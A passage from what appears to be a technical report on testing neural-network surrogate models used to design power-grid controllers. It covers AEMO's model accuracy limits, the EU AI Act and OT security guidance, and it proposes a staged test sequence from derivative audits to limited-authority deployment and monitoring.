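AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023) are more specific. For the control systems of synchronous generators, the model's linear response must match the real one to within 10% in magnitude and 5 degrees in phase at every frequency from 0.1 to at least 5 Hz. For oscillations in the same range, the decay rate and frequency must also be within 10%. Owners also submit a small-signal model, which describes the plant's response to small deviations. AEMO revised the guidelines in September 2025, but its *Power System Model Guidelines (PSMG) and Data Sheets Consultation* (2025) describes the changes as minimal.

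The frequency response of a linear model is C(sI − A)⁻¹B, so a limit on its error is also a limit on the combined error in A and B. The neural ODE that Kang and colleagues trained on the example generator shows how strict this limit is. The guidelines apply the frequency-response limit to control systems and not to the rotor itself, but the same calculation works for the response of the rotor's angle to mechanical power:

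| Quantity | Error of the neural ODE | AEMO's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of decay | 5% | 10% | pass |
| Frequency of the swing | 3% | 10% | pass |
| Largest magnitude error, at 0.28 Hz | 13% | 10% | fail |
| Largest phase error, at 0.23 Hz | 11 degrees | 5 degrees | fail |

An engineer who looked only at the decaying swing would accept this model. Measuring its frequency response would lead them to reject it, even though its LQR gain was almost perfect. AEMO's limits are therefore a good default, but neither failing nor passing them proves whether a particular controller is safe. The corrected simulation of the 1996 outage got the crucial point right by predicting that the swings would grow, but at the end the real swings were growing about 25% faster than the simulated ones.

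The frequency-response limit applies only to synchronous generators, whose equations engineers usually know. For inverters, AEMO warns that small-signal models derived from its coarser type of simulation may be inadequate. The damping limit does apply to inverters, and AEMO can extend it from 5 to 25 Hz at their connection points. But it covers only the damping of observed oscillations, and no rule covers the whole linear response of inverters, the plants for which engineers most want surrogates.

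### AI law and guidance

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems intended as safety components in the electricity supply as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, make human oversight possible and declare the system's accuracy, among other duties. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify which quantities must be accurate, so a provider could presumably report only trajectory errors.

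The Act may not apply to every controller designed with a surrogate. Its recitals describe the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A neural network that disconnects customers in an emergency probably fits this description, while a generator's voltage regulator may not. An LQR controller might not even count as an AI system, because the neural network is used only during design, to determine a few numbers in a fixed formula, and only that formula runs on the grid.

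The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, have also published guidance with partners in five other countries on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns that a model becomes less accurate when new data differ from its training data, and that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. It recommends continuous testing, human oversight and failsafe mechanisms, but does not set a technical standard for derivatives.

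The guidance also advises owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. An established method would work for the example generator, since its swing equation gives A and B directly. A surrogate is easier to justify for an inverter with secret controls, but a controller designed with it must still outperform a conventional one tuned in EMT simulations.

### A test sequence

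The sequence of steps below is based on these rules and on the weaknesses that researchers have found in learned models. Steps labeled "established" are already part of operator practice or standards for conventional plants and models, but applying any of them to a neural surrogate is new.

| Step | Purpose | Fail if | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unseen inputs and grid layouts | Find conditions in which even the predictions are wrong | The error is too large in any one group of conditions | Comparison with measurements is established; withholding whole layouts is a proposal |
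| 2. Derivative audit | Check the quantities the design uses | An important effect has the wrong sign, or the controller fails with the measured derivatives | Proposal |
| 3. Eigenvalues, damping and frequency response | Find small errors that matter for stability | The errors exceed 10%, or 5 degrees in phase | Established for generator controls in Australia |
| 4. Closed-loop EMT simulation | Find missing delays, limits and fast states | Any oscillation persists or grows | Established |
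| 5. Hardware in the loop | Test the real processor, sensors and software | The hardware misses a deadline or departs from the simulation | Established for inverters |
| 6. Advisory operation | Compare the controller's choices with real events | It recommends a harmful action | Proposal |
| 7. Limited authority with a fallback | Limit the damage from errors that remain | The controller feeds an oscillation, or the fallback fails | Proposal |

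The order of these tests matters because the early ones need less computation and make later failures easier to explain. If a controller oscillates in an electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation, the cause could be a wrong derivative, a delay or a current limit. An engineer who has already audited the derivatives can rule out a wrong derivative.

### Testing the surrogate

First, engineers should withhold whole conditions from training, such as every fault on one line or every run with one grid layout. Test samples drawn at random from the training runs resemble the training data too closely. Each group of conditions also needs its own error limit, because an average over mostly familiar conditions would hide a failure like the one Zheng and colleagues' neural ODE had after a deep voltage sag.

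A change of layout can also remove an equilibrium. Suppose the example generator runs at a mechanical power of 0.4, and losing a line raises the reactance X from 2 to 3. The maximum power the generator can deliver to the grid falls from 0.5 to 0.33, so the rotor has no equilibrium angle and, without a controller, falls out of step. A surrogate trained only at X = 2, with no input for the layout, would predict that the rotor stays at 53 degrees.

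The finite-difference step in the derivative audit has to be small enough to approximate the derivative well, but large enough that errors in the measured angles don't distort the result. At a mechanical power of 0.3, the true sensitivity of the generator's resting angle is 2.5. Changing the power by 0.1 in both directions gives 2.58, which is 3% too high, about the same error as in the derivatives being audited. A change of 0.01 reduces this error to 0.03%, but if each angle is wrong by up to 0.001 radians, the result can be off by up to 4%. Engineers can check whether the step size matters by repeating the test with half and double the change.

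The audit also has to cover the states the controller will drive the system into. Engineers can run the proposed controller in the simulator, record the states and inputs it produces, and audit the surrogate at those points. If they redesign the controller, they need to repeat this, as the chaotic system of Kong and Fresca showed. Near a current limit, the audit needs a test point on each side because the derivative changes abruptly between them.

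When an inverter's code is hidden, engineers can't shift its internal states one at a time, but they can still add a small oscillation to its voltage or set-point and measure the response at several frequencies. An audit of four inputs at 20 operating points, with two runs for each combination, would take 160 simulations. At 20 minutes each, running them one after another would take a little over two days, which is reasonable for a controller that will operate for years. Testing the plant alone against a simple grid would take much less time.

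No single percentage works as an error limit for every design, because LQR depends on the sizes of A and B, while gradient tuning depends mainly on the direction of the gradient. For LQR, a better test is to insert the measured derivatives into the closed loop A − BK and check that every oscillation is still well damped. A design that passes only with the surrogate's own derivatives fails the test.

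The third step, checking the eigenvalues, is worth doing even after a successful audit because a small error in A can reverse the sign of a weak damping term. For the lightly damped generator of Kang and colleagues, whose swings decay at 0.05 per second, AEMO's limit allows an error of about 0.005 per second. The stiffness entry of −8.66 makes up nearly all of that generator's A, so a 3% error in A overall is about 0.26. If all of that error were in the damping entry, the decay rate would be wrong by 0.13 per second, about 26 times the limit.

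### Testing the closed loop

The LQR controller that Kang and colleagues computed from their neural ODE would meet the audit criterion, since the real linearised loop is well damped. But the controller has not yet been tested with a realistic turbine.

Suppose the turbine can change its power by at most 20%, or 0.06 units. The controller requests 9.6 units of power per radian, so a deviation of 0.36 degrees reaches this limit. The linear calculation therefore describes only very small swings. If the turbine also lags by half a second, the linear loop is unstable, but the power limit stops the swings from growing indefinitely. An approximate calculation gives a permanent oscillation of about 0.4 degrees every 1.3 seconds, which drives the turbine's valves to both limits in each cycle.

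A test that only checked whether the generator stayed connected would pass this controller. The failure criterion should therefore also cover sustained oscillations of any size and how hard the equipment has to work. Inverters in Australia's West Murray Zone had oscillations of this general kind.

EMT runs should include the longest plausible delays, with and without the limits on power and current, as well as faults, weak connections and the loss of nearby lines. Increasing each delay until the loop fails is more informative than a single pass, because it shows how much margin remains. This controller tolerates about 0.08 seconds of pure delay. NERC considers 30 measurements per second sufficient for recording synchronous generators. If the controller receives measurements at that rate, a value can be 0.033 seconds old before the next one arrives, which alone uses about 40% of the margin.

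Hardware-in-the-loop tests then replace parts of the simulation with the real controller. They can reveal slow computation (the problem with DeePC on Graf and colleagues' chip), rounding errors and software mistakes, but not errors in the grid model, because the grid is still simulated. Under the MOD-026-2 draft, hardware-in-the-loop results count as evidence for an inverter's EMT model. A draft compliance template from the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC, 2026) includes guidance on such tests.

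### The first months on the grid

In advisory operation, the controller receives live measurements and calculates its actions, but an operator or the existing controller makes the decisions. An operator can judge each recommendation for slow decisions, such as voltage set-points. Swings that last a few seconds are too fast for an operator to do this, so engineers have to compare the recorded recommendations with what happened afterwards.

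This step reveals bad sensors, unfamiliar conditions and obviously wrong recommendations, but little about rare events. If five severe faults occur during the trial and the controller handles them all correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Advisory operation also doesn't test the closed loop, because the old controller still determines the inputs. Engineers can partly make up for this by adding a small test signal to the input. For the example generator, an oscillation of 0.005 in mechanical power at the natural frequency moves the angle by about 2 degrees. For the lightly damped generator, it moves the angle by almost 10 degrees, so the signal has to be much smaller.

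When the controller finally acts, a limit on its power also limits the damage it can do. In the worst case, it pushes with full power in the direction the rotor is already moving. The swing then grows until the generator's damping removes energy as fast as the controller adds it, at an amplitude of

4 b u_max / (π d ω_n)

where u_max is the limit on the controller's power, b is the entry in B, d is the damping coefficient divided by the inertia, and ω_n is the natural frequency. With a limit of 0.01, the example generator would swing by about 5 degrees in each direction. The lightly damped one would swing by about 25 degrees with the same limit. Engineers should therefore set the limit according to the grid's weakest damping, and not simply as a percentage of the plant's rating.

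A fallback also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the surrogate. In the swing equation, extra mechanical power Δp adds energy to the swing at a rate of Δp × ω. If this product is positive on average over a full swing, the controller is adding energy to the swing and should hand over to the fallback. The calculation has to use the measured power, not the controller's command, because with a turbine lag of half a second, the LQR controller's commands always appear to damp the swing while the delivered power adds energy to it. Delivered power is easier to measure for a battery than for a steam turbine.

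The fallback can be the previous controller or a simple function of the local frequency. Engineers also have to test the fallback and the switch between the two controllers in the earlier steps. Turning the new controller off is safe only if the grid is stable without it. It may no longer be stable if operators have used the extra damping to send more power over long lines.

### Monitoring and re-testing

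A controller can end up operating outside the conditions it was tested in even when each measurement looks normal on its own. If the loss of a line raises the example generator's reactance from 2 to 3 at a mechanical power of 0.3, the resting angle moves from 37 to 64 degrees, and the entry of A that was −2 becomes −0.73. The rotor may often have passed through 64 degrees during swings in the training data, but it never rested there. A monitor should therefore compare combinations of measurements with the audited operating points, and reduce the controller's authority when no audited point is close.

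Comparing the surrogate's predictions with new measurements is also useful, but it has the same weakness as testing predictions before deployment. If an input hardly varies, the predictions can stay accurate even after that input's effect has changed. Occasional small test signals would let engineers measure the derivatives again. Using test signals this way is a proposal, but performance monitoring and periodic tests of conventional plants are not new. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) lists both among the topics of a draft NERC guideline for inverter-based plants.

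Testing at fixed intervals is not enough, because a software update can change the equipment overnight. In its 2025 alert, NERC urges owners to track firmware updates, partly because an update can reset control settings to their factory values. The MOD-026-2 draft gives owners 180 days to submit an updated model after a change in the plant's dynamic response. That delay may be acceptable for a conventional planning study, but a controller designed on the old model would be acting on a different plant in the meantime. The controller should therefore switch to its fallback before the update and stay there until the plant has passed a new derivative audit and new closed-loop tests. In the same alert, NERC similarly urges owners to verify changes before making them in the field.

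Changes elsewhere in the grid can matter as much as changes in the plant. Henry reports that on July 22, 2026, data centers in the utility Dominion's area cut their demand by roughly 3.8 gigawatts after a fault, even though the protection had cleared the fault as expected. A surrogate trained on recordings from before these data centers existed would not have learned this response. Operators should also repeat the tests when large loads, new inverters or new lines connect nearby, even if the plant itself has not changed.
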